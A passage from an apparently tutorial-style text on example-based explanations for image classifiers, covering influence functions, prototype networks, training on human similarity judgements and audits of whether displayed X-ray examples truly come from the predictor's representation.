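| Cosine similarity of head gradients (higher is closer) | 0.991 | 0.9999 | 0.988 |

The gradient measure picks $b$, but mostly by luck. It ranks $a$ above the case at (1, 0.2), even though the head gives the same output for that case as for the new one. The first number has a weight of zero in the head but still dominates the gradient, because further training could change that weight. Gradients describe how the predictor would learn from a case, which differs from how it uses its current weights.

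Gradients for the whole network contain more information because they cover every layer, but they are also far larger. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so storing a gradient for each of 1,900 training images would take roughly 85 gigabytes, compared with 4 megabytes for the representations.

Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the gradients, and this step matters. Hanawa and colleagues found that measures without it repeatedly selected a few extreme training images, whatever the class of the test image. The formula for the head provides a likely explanation. If the predictor gives a training image's label a probability of 99%, the entries of $r$ are 0.01 in size. For a mislabelled image whose label gets only 5%, they are 0.95, which makes the gradient about 95 times longer if the representations are of similar length. Without the division, the same mislabelled image could therefore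 be retrieved for many different patients.

### Influence on the prediction

Influence functions estimate how much the loss on a new case would change if one training case were removed and the model retrained. A large increase means the training case supported the prediction. Measuring the change directly requires retraining the model once per training image. At five minutes per run, 1,900 runs would take almost a week, and retraining a large language model this way would be infeasible.

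The usual shortcut, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, avoids retraining. Apart from a constant factor, it is

$$R_{\text{IF}}(z,z') \approx \nabla \ell(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z')$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is a table that records how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. The formula resembles a comparison of gradients, with a correction for how the rest of the training data would hold the weights in place.

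Most of the difficulty with influence functions comes from the Hessian, which has one entry for every pair of weights, or more than 100 trillion for ResNet-18. Hanawa and colleagues left influence functions out of their experiments on a network with 2.2 million weights because even approximating the inverse Hessian took too long. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) also points out that the Hessian of a deep network generally has no inverse, and proposes sampling weights near the trained ones instead. This method matched the best classical methods and works on models with billions of weights. *Under the Influence* (2026) still warns that neural networks usually violate the assumptions behind the classical formula.

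If the estimate is good, it supports a strong claim that the other relevance measures can't support, which is that the predictor would have been less confident about your patient if this one had not been in the training data. But the most influential image need not resemble the new one, so it may be a poor example to show a radiologist. The effect of removing one image is also a poor guide to the effect of removing a group. If 300 training images show a chest drain, the predictor would probably behave much the same with 299, so each image could have a tiny influence even though together they caused the predictor to rely on drains. Influence functions seem more useful to a developer looking for bad training data than to someone making a diagnosis.

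### Letting the neighbours decide

All of these measures leave the predictor alone and look for cases that fit it. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, instead replace the last step of the predictor with a rule that uses cases directly. They train a neural network as usual, pass the training data through it once more to collect the representations, and discard the head. In the simplest version, the system then finds the $k$ training cases nearest to a new case and gives it their most common label:

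$$\hat{y} = \text{the most common label among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } x \text{ in } e(h)$$

The nearest-neighbour rule is now part of the predictor, and the neighbours explain its output because they produced it. In the two-number example with $k = 1$, the system is now right to show $a$, because the prediction depends on the distance to $a$, and that distance includes the first number, which the old head ignored.

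Su and colleagues note that the examples are faithful to the wrapper box and not to the original network, which may give a different label. If a team kept the original head for predictions and used the wrapper box only to supply examples, it would again be showing plain nearest neighbours.

The change adds little computation. Comparing an X-ray with 1,900 stored lists of 512 numbers takes about a million multiplications, far fewer than the network needs. But the hospital has to keep the training cases available for as long as the system runs. It also has to validate the predictor again, because any earlier accuracy figure was measured with the old head.

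In Su and colleagues' experiments on text, the nearest-neighbour rule changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for each of three language models on two tasks. But the types of error can shift even when overall accuracy barely changes. With one of the models, the share of toxic statements the system caught fell from 73.9% to 68.3%, while accuracy rose slightly. A similar shift in a pneumonia predictor would cause it to miss more patients who have pneumonia.

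Showing fewer cases than the rule used makes the explanation less faithful. Suppose that $k$ is 15 and the vote is eight for pneumonia and seven for normal. A screen showing one pneumonia image would hide how close the vote was. Su and colleagues suggest that if the nearest few cases disagree with the prediction, it may be more intuitive to show a selection whose majority matches it. That would bring back the problem with the label filter. Displaying the count of eight to seven beside the images takes little space and gives the radiologist much more information.

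A wrapper box can also help a person contest a decision, because the builder can remove training cases from the vote and check whether the label changes. Su and colleagues always found a set of cases whose removal flipped the prediction. For toxic statements, the typical set had 211 of roughly 7,000 cases. A single displayed neighbour may therefore be part of the reason for a prediction and still make almost no difference to it. The test also keeps the representation fixed, even though the removed cases helped shape it during training.

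### Networks that compare parts with prototypes

Prototype networks build the comparison in from the beginning. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers on such networks, uses ProtoPNet to explain how they work. The image layers turn a picture into a grid, with one list of numbers for each region. The network also stores prototypes, which are lists of the same length. It compares every region with every prototype and keeps the best match for each prototype.

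Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, give the similarity between a region $z$ and a prototype $p$ as

$$s(z,p) = \log\left(\frac{\lVert z-p \rVert + 1}{\lVert z-p \rVert + \varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. A distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a distance of 0.1 gives about 2.4. The final layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class. If the best match for a patch of hazy lung scores 2.4 and has a weight of 1.5 for pneumonia, it adds 3.6 to the pneumonia score.

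The software first trains the image layers and the prototypes together, pulling image regions towards prototypes of their own class and away from those of other classes. It then replaces each prototype with the closest region from a training image of that class, so that it can show the prototype as a real picture. Finally, it adjusts the weights of the last layer.

With this design, the system can truthfully say that the predictor compared these two image regions before choosing the label and used the result in the score, which a system that retrieves examples after the fact could not. The design therefore meets the causal standard of faithfulness as well as the explanatory one. However, the builder can't add prototypes to an existing predictor without retraining it, and has to decide how many to use. According to Elhadri and colleagues, fewer prototypes are easier to interpret, more of them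 tend to predict better, and nobody knows how to find the best number. They also report that these networks have not replaced ordinary ones in practice.

### When the network's match misleads people

When a prototype network shows two image regions as similar, they are in fact close in its representation. But the user sees two pictures and has to work out what makes them alike. They may well get it wrong, because similarity in the network's representation need not match similarity as people see it.

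Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 with photographs of 200 bird species. They saved the pictures of 100 species, chosen at random, as heavily compressed JPEG files, and trained three ProtoPNets on the mixed collection. Compression leaves faint marks that people hardly notice. For test birds from the compressed species, the similarity to the best-matching prototype fell sharply when they gave the networks the uncompressed version of the same photograph.

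The networks had evidently learned to use the compression marks, since the marks narrowed the answer down to half of the species. Viewers couldn't see this on the screen. It might show one bird's head matched with another's, and a viewer would assume that the match was based on the head. Hoffmann and colleagues planted this cue deliberately, so the experiment doesn't tell us how often such cues occur by accident. But a hospital that collects most of its pneumonia images from one scanner and most of its normal images from another would create a similar cue. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the danger is greater in medicine, where people are less able to spot a strange match than they are with birds.

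The later research that Elhadri and colleagues reviewed found similar gaps without planted cues. One network gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of bird images that may look quite different to people. A match doesn't show whether the network responded to shape, colour or texture. Networks usually display a prototype as a rectangle cut from a training image. The rectangle can contain several things, so viewers may see whatever they expected. In medical images, prototypes often miss the relevant region or appear in the wrong place.

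Researchers have tried to make matches easier to interpret. Some networks show several patches for each prototype so that viewers can look for what the patches have in common, and another separates colour from the other features. PIP-Net, which researchers have applied to ankle fractures, can abstain when no prototype matches confidently. These changes help, but viewers still have to guess part of what a match means.

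*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) accepts that prototype networks are faithful by construction but argues that more than a hundred overlapping concepts are too many for a clinician to weigh. Its system learns 144 visual concepts and groups them into a small number of scales, each of which contrasts two groups of diagnoses. Each class score is exactly the sum of the evidence from the scales and a fixed constant for that class. Example images illustrate the two ends of each scale, but the system doesn't compare the patient with them to reach its label, so strictly speaking it is a concept model.

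Huang and colleagues also use the records that come with the dataset to check whether each scale follows some detail of how the image was made. For chest X-rays, this check flagged the position from which the image was taken. In a test with a planted cue, removing the scale that carried it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on images where the cue was misleading. The check can only identify cues that are in the records, so it could have exposed the JPEG marks only if someone had recorded which files were compressed.

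In *Engram Memory Network*, Kim and Ha (2026) try to make the matches look more like the new image. Their network stores whole training images as prototypes and gives each a share of attention for the new image, with the shares adding up to 1. The class prediction depends on the new image only through these shares, and the system displays the prototypes with the largest shares. The network also has to reconstruct the new image through the same process, which encourages it to choose prototypes with similar visual detail, not just the right label.

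The chosen prototypes scored 17% better on visual resemblance than those of an earlier prototype network, on average over five image collections, including one of skin lesions. Kim and Ha could raise accuracy by loosening the settings that favour good examples, but the examples then became somewhat worse. The resemblance scores came from two automatic measures meant to approximate human perception, so it is unclear whether a dermatologist would see the same improvement.

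## Training one representation to predict and to match human similarity

Kim and Ha got better-looking matches by making their network reconstruct each image. Liu and colleagues instead asked people which images look alike and trained the predictor on their answers. If this works, the predictor's own nearest neighbours will look right to users, and the system won't need a separate similarity model.

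### Collecting the judgements

Liu and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, to judge which of two candidate images looked more like a reference. Each answer is a triplet $(x^r, x^+, x^-)$, where $x^r$ is the reference, $x^+$ is the chosen candidate and $x^-$ is the other one. Both candidates came from the training images because the system would later display only those.

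Eighty people answered 50 questions each about butterflies and moths, which gave 4,000 triplets, and 100 people answered 20 questions each about chest X-rays, which gave 2,000. The X-ray sessions were shorter because a pilot study had suggested that comparing X-rays was more mentally demanding. Participants in the X-ray study also read a short introduction to chest X-rays and had to answer a question about it correctly. Payments to participants came to $80 or less for each set of triplets, and radiologists would presumably charge much more.

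The participants compared the candidates with the reference by appearance. They were not asked which candidate had the same disease as the reference, and most of them could not have answered.

### Combining two losses

To the usual classification loss, Liu and colleagues added a loss for the triplets. For a single triplet, it is

$$\ell_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(d(x^r,x^+) - d(x^r,x^-) + 1,\; 0\big)$$

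where $d$ is the Euclidean distance between representations. Suppose that the chosen candidate is 2.0 from the reference and the other is 2.5. The order is right, but the loss is still 0.5 because the gap is smaller than 1. If the other candidate moves out to 3.5, the loss falls to zero and the triplet stops affecting training. If the distances were the wrong way round, 2.5 for the chosen candidate and 2.0 for the other, the loss would be 1.5.

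The total is a weighted sum over the labelled images and the triplets:

$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{class}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{triplet}}$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives an ordinary classifier, and $\lambda = 0$ gives a similarity model that learns nothing from the labels. Here, "joint model" means the model with $\lambda = 0.5$, the value Liu and colleagues used in their main experiments.

An image passes through ResNet-18 and one further layer, which outputs a representation of either 50 or 512 numbers. Both losses train this representation, so the triplets can give the predictor information that the labels leave out, for example that one peacock butterfly looks more like another peacock than like a ringlet.

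### Removing triplets that contradict the labels

Sometimes a participant judges that a pneumonia X-ray looks more like a normal one than like another case of pneumonia. The triplet loss then pulls the pneumonia image towards the normal one while the classification loss pushes the two apart. Liu and colleagues tried removing such triplets from the training set, which took out 15.75% of the insect triplets and 20.69% of the X-ray triplets.

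The table gives test results for models with 512 numbers. "Agreement" is the share of human comparisons that a model's distances match.

| Model | Insects: correct labels | Insects: agreement | X-rays: correct labels | X-rays: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 97.5% | 63.1% | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| Joint model, all triplets | 100% | 74.1% | 96.8% | 60.2% |
| Joint model, filtered triplets | 97.5% | 70.9% | 97.1% | 56.1% |
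| Similarity model, all triplets | – | 74.8% | – | 61.8% |

On insects, the joint model matched people's similarity judgements almost as well as the similarity model did, with no loss of accuracy. The test set had only 40 insects, though, so a single picture accounts for 2.5 points. On X-rays, the joint model was half a point less accurate, or about three images out of 633, and its agreement with people improved little. When trained on filtered triplets, it agreed with people slightly less often than the ordinary classifier did, partly because the test still included the kind of judgement that the filter had removed from training.

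On the insect comparisons, Liu and colleagues tested LPIPS, a ready-made measure of perceptual similarity that would make the data collection unnecessary. It matched people's answers about 55% of the time, less often than the ordinary classifier did.

### A simulation with invented insects

To control how well human similarity fits the task, Liu and colleagues generated 2,000 pictures of two fictional kinds of insect. The insects vary in head size, body size, tail length and texture. An insect with a mid-sized head and body is a "Weevil", and any other is a "Vespula", regardless of tail length or texture.

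A formula played the part of the person. It measured the similarity of two insects $a$ and $b$ as a weighted distance over the four features:

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

Liu and colleagues changed the weights to make the simulated person attend to useful or useless features. They scored each setting by how accurately this person would classify an insect from its most similar neighbour. The score ran from 50%, when only tail and texture counted, to 100%, when all four features counted equally. Each setting had 40,000 triplets.

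The joint model labelled practically every test insect correctly and matched 96.8% of the simulated person's comparisons, compared with 97.3% for the similarity model. Moving $\lambda$ from 0.8 to 0.2 changed each figure by less than half a percentage point, probably because a representation of 512 numbers can easily encode four features. The trade-off between accuracy and human similarity may be larger with a smaller representation or harder images.

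Liu and colleagues then showed the simulated person the nearest example from each class (neutral selection) and recorded how often it chose the right label. The columns give the score of the simulated person's own sense of similarity.

| Source of the examples | 50% | 80% | 92% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 75.3% | 89.9% | 89.7% | 92.9% |
| Similarity model | 56.8% | 77.5% | 86.8% | 100% |
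| Joint model, filtered triplets | 75.9% | 90.1% | 94.9% | 100% |
| Joint model, all triplets | 60.3% | 80.1% | 88.0% | 100% |

The joint model did best only when the triplets were filtered. When trained on all of them, it provided worse examples than the ordinary classifier unless human similarity already matched the task perfectly.

The filter seems to help mainly by removing judgements that conflict with the labels, rather than by adding information about the labels. Liu and colleagues checked this in the 92% setting by building triplets from the labels alone, always treating the insect from the same class as the more similar one. Accuracy dropped to 72.3%. When they instead kept only triplets whose two candidates belonged to the same class, accuracy was 96.0%. Those triplets carry no information about which class an insect is in and can't contradict the labels, so the useful information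 seems to be about resemblance within a class.

### When resemblance has nothing to do with the label

The difference between justification and persuasion is clearest in the 50% setting. The simulated person looks only at tail and texture, so its similarity judgments don't help tell the two insects apart. Liu and colleagues also tested persuasive selection in this setting.

| Source of the examples | Neutral selection | Persuasive selection |
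|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 75.3% | 70.4% |
| Similarity model | 56.8% | 90.6% |
| Joint model | 75.9% | 100% |

With the similarity model, the person was right 56.8% of the time under neutral selection, not far above guessing, and 90.6% of the time under persuasive selection. Both used the same archive and distances, but persuasive selection also used a predicted label to decide which class would supply the close match and which the distant one, so the pictures would have supported a wrong label just as well. The person followed the close match, and therefore the label, without learning anything about heads or bodies.

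A similarity model has no classification head, as Liu and colleagues point out in their appendix, so something else must have supplied the predicted labels. Liu and colleagues do not report what it was, and neither does Liu (2024) in *Empowering Humans with Machines*, a dissertation that presents the same experiments.

This affects how much can be concluded from the 90.6%. The similarity model ranked insects almost exactly as the simulated person did, so the person should nearly always have preferred the nearest example to the furthest. Accuracy under persuasive selection should therefore be close to the accuracy of the labels. Labels from the ordinary classifier, which was almost perfect, should have produced a figure near 100%. Since the figure was 90.6%, the labels used were probably wrong about one time in ten.

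A second version of the simulation, in which a straight line separates the classes, gives more reason for caution. There the similarity model's accuracy under persuasive selection was 47.3%, 65.3%, 44.1% and 38.1% in the four settings, and one confidence interval was plus or minus 175 percentage points. Results below 50% are hard to explain if an accurate predictor supplied the labels. The 90.6% figure illustrates how choosing pictures to support a label can steer someone toward it, but it doesn't measure how strongly a real similarity model would persuade people when paired with a real predictor.

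Persuasive selection is also a poor test of a representation's quality. When Liu and colleagues cut the number of training triplets from 20,000 to 312, the joint model's results under neutral selection fell towards those of the ordinary classifier, but its results under persuasive selection stayed at 100%.

The 75% figures under neutral selection are also higher than expected. Tail and texture don't predict the label, so a person who looks only at them should be right half the time. The other 25 points can only come from how the representation chose the two pictures. One plausible explanation is that the neighbour from the insect's own class can match its tail and texture, while the neighbour from the other class is whichever one lies nearest the boundary, regardless of its tail. The picture from the correct class would then tend to look more similar to the insect. So the pictures can still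 reveal something about the predicted label, even though neutral selection hides it. This helps the person when the predictor is right and would mislead them when it is wrong.

### A shared representation can still persuade

Liu and colleagues proposed the joint model to get convincing examples without turning justification into persuasion, but it doesn't fully succeed in the 50% setting. In 91.7% of comparisons, the simulated person preferred the joint model's example from the predicted class to the ordinary classifier's. Since this person sees only tail and texture, the joint model must have been choosing insects that matched in both. Those features can't have contributed much to its predictions, which were almost always right.

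The joint model's examples come from the same representation that feeds the head. Training on the triplets made that representation record tail and texture, but the head doesn't have to use those features. If it doesn't, they affect which case is nearest without affecting the label, like the unused first number in the two-number example. A user would see two insects with the same tail and wrongly conclude that the tail affected the label.

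There is a more general way to see this. Multiply one number in the representation by ten, and divide its weight in the head by ten. Every prediction stays the same, but that number now counts ten times as much in the distance, so the nearest neighbours can change completely. The same is true of any reversible linear transformation $W$. If $a' = Wa$ and $w' = (W^{-1})^{\top} w$, then

$$w' \cdot a' = w \cdot a$$

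A team could change the distances in its representation to please users, adjust the prediction head to compensate, and still truthfully say that the examples come from the predictor's own representation. Sharing a representation is useful because it rules out a similarity model unconnected to the predictor, but it doesn't establish that an example resembles the new case in the respects that determined the label.

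This problem is less serious when people judge similarity by the same features the predictor uses. For butterflies and moths, both probably use wing markings. But for the collapsed-lung predictor that relies on chest drains, triplets from people who compare lungs would add information about lungs to the representation, and the head could still use the drain. The examples would then hide the predictor's reliance on the drain, much as examples from a separate similarity model would. A builder who trains a joint model should therefore also search by distance between contributions, and look closely at cases where the two searches return different examples.

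### The experiments with people

Liu and colleagues ran both tasks with participants from Prolific. Each question showed a test image and two labelled examples, one from each class, and the participant chose a label. Participants never saw the predicted label. In the insect task, 30 people were assigned to each of five conditions, and everyone labelled all 40 test images. In the X-ray task, about 250 people remained after those who failed attention checks were excluded.

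| Examples on the screen | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Ordinary classifier, neutral selection | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Joint model, neutral selection | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Ordinary classifier, persuasive selection | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Joint model, persuasive selection | 97.8% | 90.0% |

The gains from the joint model are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. With the ordinary classifier's nearest neighbours, people were 17 points less accurate on insects than with random pictures, and no more accurate on X-rays. A builder who follows the standard practice of showing nearest neighbours from the last hidden layer could therefore be making users less accurate than random examples would.

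The insect study also shows that a simulated user can be badly misleading. Before recruiting anyone, Liu and colleagues used a similarity model to simulate participants, and they used its results to help choose which versions of the models to test. For the two versions they chose, the simulated participants scored 87.5% with the ordinary classifier's neighbours and the same with the joint model's. Real people scored 60.5% with the classifier's neighbours and 95.3% with the joint model's. The simulation did not predict this difference of about 35 points, which is a reason to be careful with the invented insects as well.

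On the X-rays, people who used the joint model's examples were right 79.1% of the time, while the ordinary predictor alone was right 97.3% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every prediction. The study compares sources of examples, and it can't show that examples improve on the predictor. It also shows little about errors, where an independent human judgement would be most valuable. In the insect study, the joint model got only one of the 40 test pictures wrong.

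The participants also worked quickly, taking a median of under four minutes for the whole insect study, or about six seconds a picture. That is enough time to match two images by eye, but a radiologist would read a difficult X-ray quite differently.

### What people were not asked

Liu and colleagues tested justification more directly in a separate experiment. They showed people a test image with two examples from the predicted class, the nearest according to the joint model and the nearest according to the ordinary classifier, and asked which looked closer to the test image. On insects, people chose the joint model's example 53.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 56%. On X-rays, they chose it 51.6% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from 50%.

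These preferences are tiny compared with the 35-point gain in accuracy. Most of that gain probably came from the contrast between the two pictures on the screen. A system that justifies its prediction with a single example lacks that contrast, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence that joint training would make its examples more convincing.

Liu and colleagues did not show participants examples from a separate similarity model, because such a model "cannot make predictions on class labels" and so can't identify which examples belong to the predicted class. This reason is not very convincing. Neutral selection needs only the labels of the stored images, which the system already has, and persuasive selection could have combined the similarity model with the ordinary classifier's prediction. Liu and colleagues warn about this combination.

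They never tested on people the claim that a second model turns justification into persuasion. They argued for it from the meanings of the two words, and it holds up well as an argument about meaning. It doesn't show whether such examples lead people to accept more wrong predictions. Testing that would take an experiment that shows participants the prediction and includes cases where it is wrong.

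All the judgements came from laypeople in the United States. Liu and colleagues expect the method to work with experts too, but note that crowdworkers may judge by whatever is most salient and miss the feature that matters medically. They also warn that judgements based on X-rays of one gender or racial group could make the representation less reliable for others.

### Later work on human similarity

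Researchers were fitting representations to human judgements before the joint model existed. Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming neural network visual representations to predict human judgments of similarity*, left a trained network unchanged and applied a linear transformation to its output. On pictures of birds, distances in the transformed representation predicted 89% of human choices, up from 72%. The method takes little computation, but the transformation can magnify numbers that the head barely uses.

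Human judgements are expensive to collect at scale. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore fitted a large vision model, the teacher, to an existing set of odd-one-out judgements and used it to generate artificial judgements for a much larger collection of photographs. They then trained other models to reproduce the teacher's judgements, including the uncertainty in those judgements. When all three images came from the same category, the aligned models matched the human choice between 59% and 63% of the time, compared with 46% for the unaligned classifier mentioned earlier.

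This alignment often made the models better at other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested classification from a single labelled example per class, and accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. The models also performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images. For everyday photographs, matching human similarity needn't reduce accuracy. This fits the results for the invented insects, where the two goals conflicted only to the extent that human similarity disagreed with the labels. Matching laypeople's comparisons of X-rays seems less likely to preserve accuracy.

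If a team aligns the vision model first and then trains a classification head on it, the result is a predictor that uses the aligned representation. A team that keeps its old predictor and uses the aligned model only to search for examples has a separate similarity model, however good the matches look.

Two recent projects concern what "similar" should mean. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025), people watched three short videos of social scenes and picked the odd one out. They were told to "focus on what the people are doing". An instruction to focus on the setting would presumably have produced a different model. The training combined a triplet loss with a second loss that matched the model's distances to a table of human similarities. Triplets show only which of two videos is closer to a third, so the second loss adds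 information about how much closer it is.

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) collects similarity judgements made with a context image present. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity depends on context and isn't symmetric, so no single distance can capture it. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can still fit human judgements very well if the weight of each dimension changes with the context. A radiologist looking for pneumonia and one checking the size of the heart may reasonably disagree about which old X-ray is most like the new one. When participants judging triplets are asked only which image "looks more similar", each has to choose a context.

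### Similarity from experts' records

Hospitals already have a large store of expert judgement in their radiology reports. *RadIR* (2025) uses the similarity of two reports as a proxy for the similarity of their images, and trains a retrieval system to rank images in the same order. Users can also restrict the search to one anatomical structure, which solves part of the problem of context. Such rankings could replace crowdworkers' answers in the joint loss, with the X-ray whose report is more similar serving as $x^+$. However, a report contains only what the radiologist thought worth writing down, so it may omit a visual cue that the predictor uses.

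Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *QureRadEmbed*, spell out what should make two reports similar. A language model extracts the stated findings, and fixed rules compare them. Whether a finding is present and how large it is each have a weight of 2.5, severity has 1.2, the side of the body has 1.0 and certainty has 0.6. For two sizes $a$ and $b$, the score is

$$s(a,b) = 1 - 2\,\frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)}$$

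Prabhu and colleagues trained a model on scores for pairs of nodules. A pair measuring 8 and 10 millimetres scores 0.6, and a pair measuring 5 and 10 millimetres scores 0. The model compares 1,000 pairs of reports in 9 seconds. A system that writes out its assessment takes 46 minutes but agrees better with radiologists.

An auditor can read written rules, object to a weight and have it changed, which nobody can do with 2,000 crowdworkers' clicks. But the rules describe what ought to matter in a comparison, and a predictor trained on pneumonia labels may be using something else.

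Published case reports are another source. *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (2026) pairs images from articles that cite one another, matched on the type of abnormality in the context of both cases. The pairs come from the text without any image model, so a builder can use them to compare representations, including the predictor's own. They are harder to use for triplet training because the dataset lists only similar pairs. Unlisted pairs may also be similar, so a randomly chosen $x^-$ could train the predictor to separate two similar patients. Many of the images also contain arrows or letters, and a model trained on the pairs could learn to match those marks unless the builder crops or masks them.

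## Testing whether the examples reflect the prediction

At the start of an audit, the auditor usually sees an example next to a prediction, such as an old pneumonia X-ray next to "pneumonia", and the team that built the system says the example came from the predictor. The team may believe this and still be wrong. Some of the checks below take an afternoon and others need days of computing, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones.

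### Tracing where the examples came from

The auditor should first write down everything that determined which image appeared on the screen:

- the model that computed the representation, with the exact version of its weights
- the layer, and how the model combines its numbers if it computes a separate list for each part of the image
- the resizing and cropping of the images
- the distance formula, and whether the search is exact or approximate
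- the index, which is the stored table of representations that the system searches, and the date of its last rebuild
- the label filter and any minimum similarity

Such records go out of date, so the auditor should test them. An easy check is to feed the classification head the list of numbers that the system used to search for a patient's neighbours. The head will return the probability on the screen, say 0.92, if the list is the predictor's last representation, and almost certainly a different probability if the list came from another model. The auditor can also run about 50 stored images through the current predictor and compare the resulting representations with those in the index, which should match apart from rounding. Another useful test is to repeat the search for 100 past patients, comparing each one with every stored image. If a different example comes first, the system may have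 an undocumented filter, or an approximate search may be missing the nearest case.

One common source of mismatch is an off-the-shelf image encoder, a network that somebody else trained to turn images into lists of numbers. With one, a team can add similar-case search to an existing predictor in a day. Even when the predictor and the search share an encoder, they may use different parts of its output. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied five encoders that divide an image into patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch, plus a summary list for the whole image. They made tiny changes to X-rays and trained simple classifiers to tell the altered images from the originals. The classifiers scored between 0.500 and 0.524 with the summary list, where 0.5 is guessing, and close to 1 with the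 lists for the patches that contained the change.

Suppose a predictor uses the patches and labels an X-ray "nodule" because of a spot 5 millimetres across. A search on the summary list might return an X-ray without such a spot as a close match. The documentation would correctly list the same encoder for the predictor and the search.

Updating the predictor without rebuilding the index is harder to notice, because the old and new lists usually have the same length and the search runs without an error. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested a similar mismatch in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*. They fitted classifiers for 14 chest findings on one model's representations, then applied them directly to another model's representations of the same length. The average score was 0.506, no better than guessing. Fitting a linear conversion between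 the two models on 4,096 unlabelled X-rays brought the classifiers back to 98.7% of their original score. For an archive of 1,900 images, recomputing every list is simpler.

### Measuring neighbour overlap

Neighbour overlap puts a number on the difference between two representations. Let $A_k(i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of image $i$ in one representation and $B_k(i)$ its $k$ nearest neighbours in the other. Over $N$ images,

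$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|A_k(i)\cap B_k(i)|}{k}$$

If the two representations have three of a patient's ten neighbours in common, that patient contributes 0.3.

When a team says that its examples come from the predictor, the auditor compares the system's neighbours with neighbours recomputed from the predictor. The overlap should be 1, or slightly less if the search is approximate. When the team openly uses a separate similarity model, there is no fixed target for the overlap, so the auditor needs reference values. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues provide some for chest X-rays, measured on 2,500 images with $k = 10$.

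| Pair compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two random sets of neighbours | 0.004 |
| A public model and an untrained network | 0.036 |
| Two public models | 0.091 |
| Two label-trained models that differ only in random seed | 0.062 to 0.100 |
| Two models trained by one of four other methods, differing only in random seed | 0.411 to 0.802 |

The public models were 18 image encoders. When two of them each picked the ten nearest neighbours of the same X-ray, they shared fewer than one on average. Many were built for photographs or microscope slides, so some disagreement about chest X-rays is to be expected.

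For the label-trained models, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did the training themselves, using the same X-rays, labels for 13 findings and starting weights each time. They changed only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training images. More surprisingly, two such models still shared fewer than one in ten neighbours. Models that had learned by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, or by matching X-rays to their reports, shared far more.

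One possible explanation is that labels constrain only the directions of a representation that separate the findings, but the researchers did not test this in these models. It fits the earlier observation that an image can move in 511 of 512 directions without changing a two-class prediction. Training may leave the images' positions along those directions largely to chance, even though these positions still affect the distance.

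Retraining a hospital's predictor could therefore replace nearly every example, even if the predictions hardly change. A radiologist who reopens a patient's file after an update may see a different old X-ray beside the same label. The predictor in the running example is a smaller network with two classes, so the overlap between its old and new examples could be higher or lower. The builder should measure it by training the predictor twice and comparing the examples.

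### What low overlap proves

If a team says its examples come from the predictor but the overlap is 0.1, either the statement is false or the index is out of date. Low overlap is conclusive here because the auditor is comparing the system with the team's own description of it.

For a system that openly uses a similarity model, an overlap of 0.1 means that the predictor's own distances would have produced mostly different neighbours. It doesn't show that the two models respond to different features of the image, since the overlap between the predictor and a retrained copy of it could be just as low. Multiplying one number in a representation by ten and adjusting the head to compensate can also change the neighbours without changing any predictions.

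Low overlap also does not show that either model is inaccurate. Among the public models, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's accuracy and its agreement with the others. In their own experiments on chest X-rays, training on labels produced the least overlap of the five methods but the second most accurate models.

High overlap also needs careful interpretation. The hospital collection that an X-ray came from accounted for 48% of the variation in overlap between images, the direction of the X-ray beam for 36%, and the medical findings for only 10%. Some variation is counted in more than one of these shares, so they can't be added together. The models agreed most about children's X-rays, probably because other children's X-rays are obviously the closest matches. An auditor can reduce these effects by measuring overlap among images from the same hospital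 that were taken from the same direction.

The label filter also changes the reference values. If the system searches only 950 pneumonia images, two random sets of ten would overlap by about 0.011. If the screen shows a single example, the overlap of ten neighbours is less relevant than that example's rank in the predictor's own ordering. An image ranked second of 950 is nearly what the predictor's representation would have supplied, and one ranked 600th has little to do with that representation, but a test of whether the nearest cases match would count both as misses.

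Agreement with experts can't substitute for these tests. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues showed a radiologist 300 triplets, each with a reference X-ray and two candidates, and asked which candidate was clinically more similar to the reference. A second radiologist judged 100 of them and made the same choice in 73. The public models matched the first radiologist between 42.7% and 51.3% of the time, and the models trained on labels between 44.2% and 52.2%. None did significantly better than guessing. The triplets were drawn at random, and exactly one candidate shared a finding with the reference in only 77 of them, so many of the questions may have had no good answer. The models did no better on those 77, although that is a small sample. A predictor's own neighbours may therefore accurately reflect its representation but still look arbitrary to a radiologist.

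### Comparing with a randomised predictor

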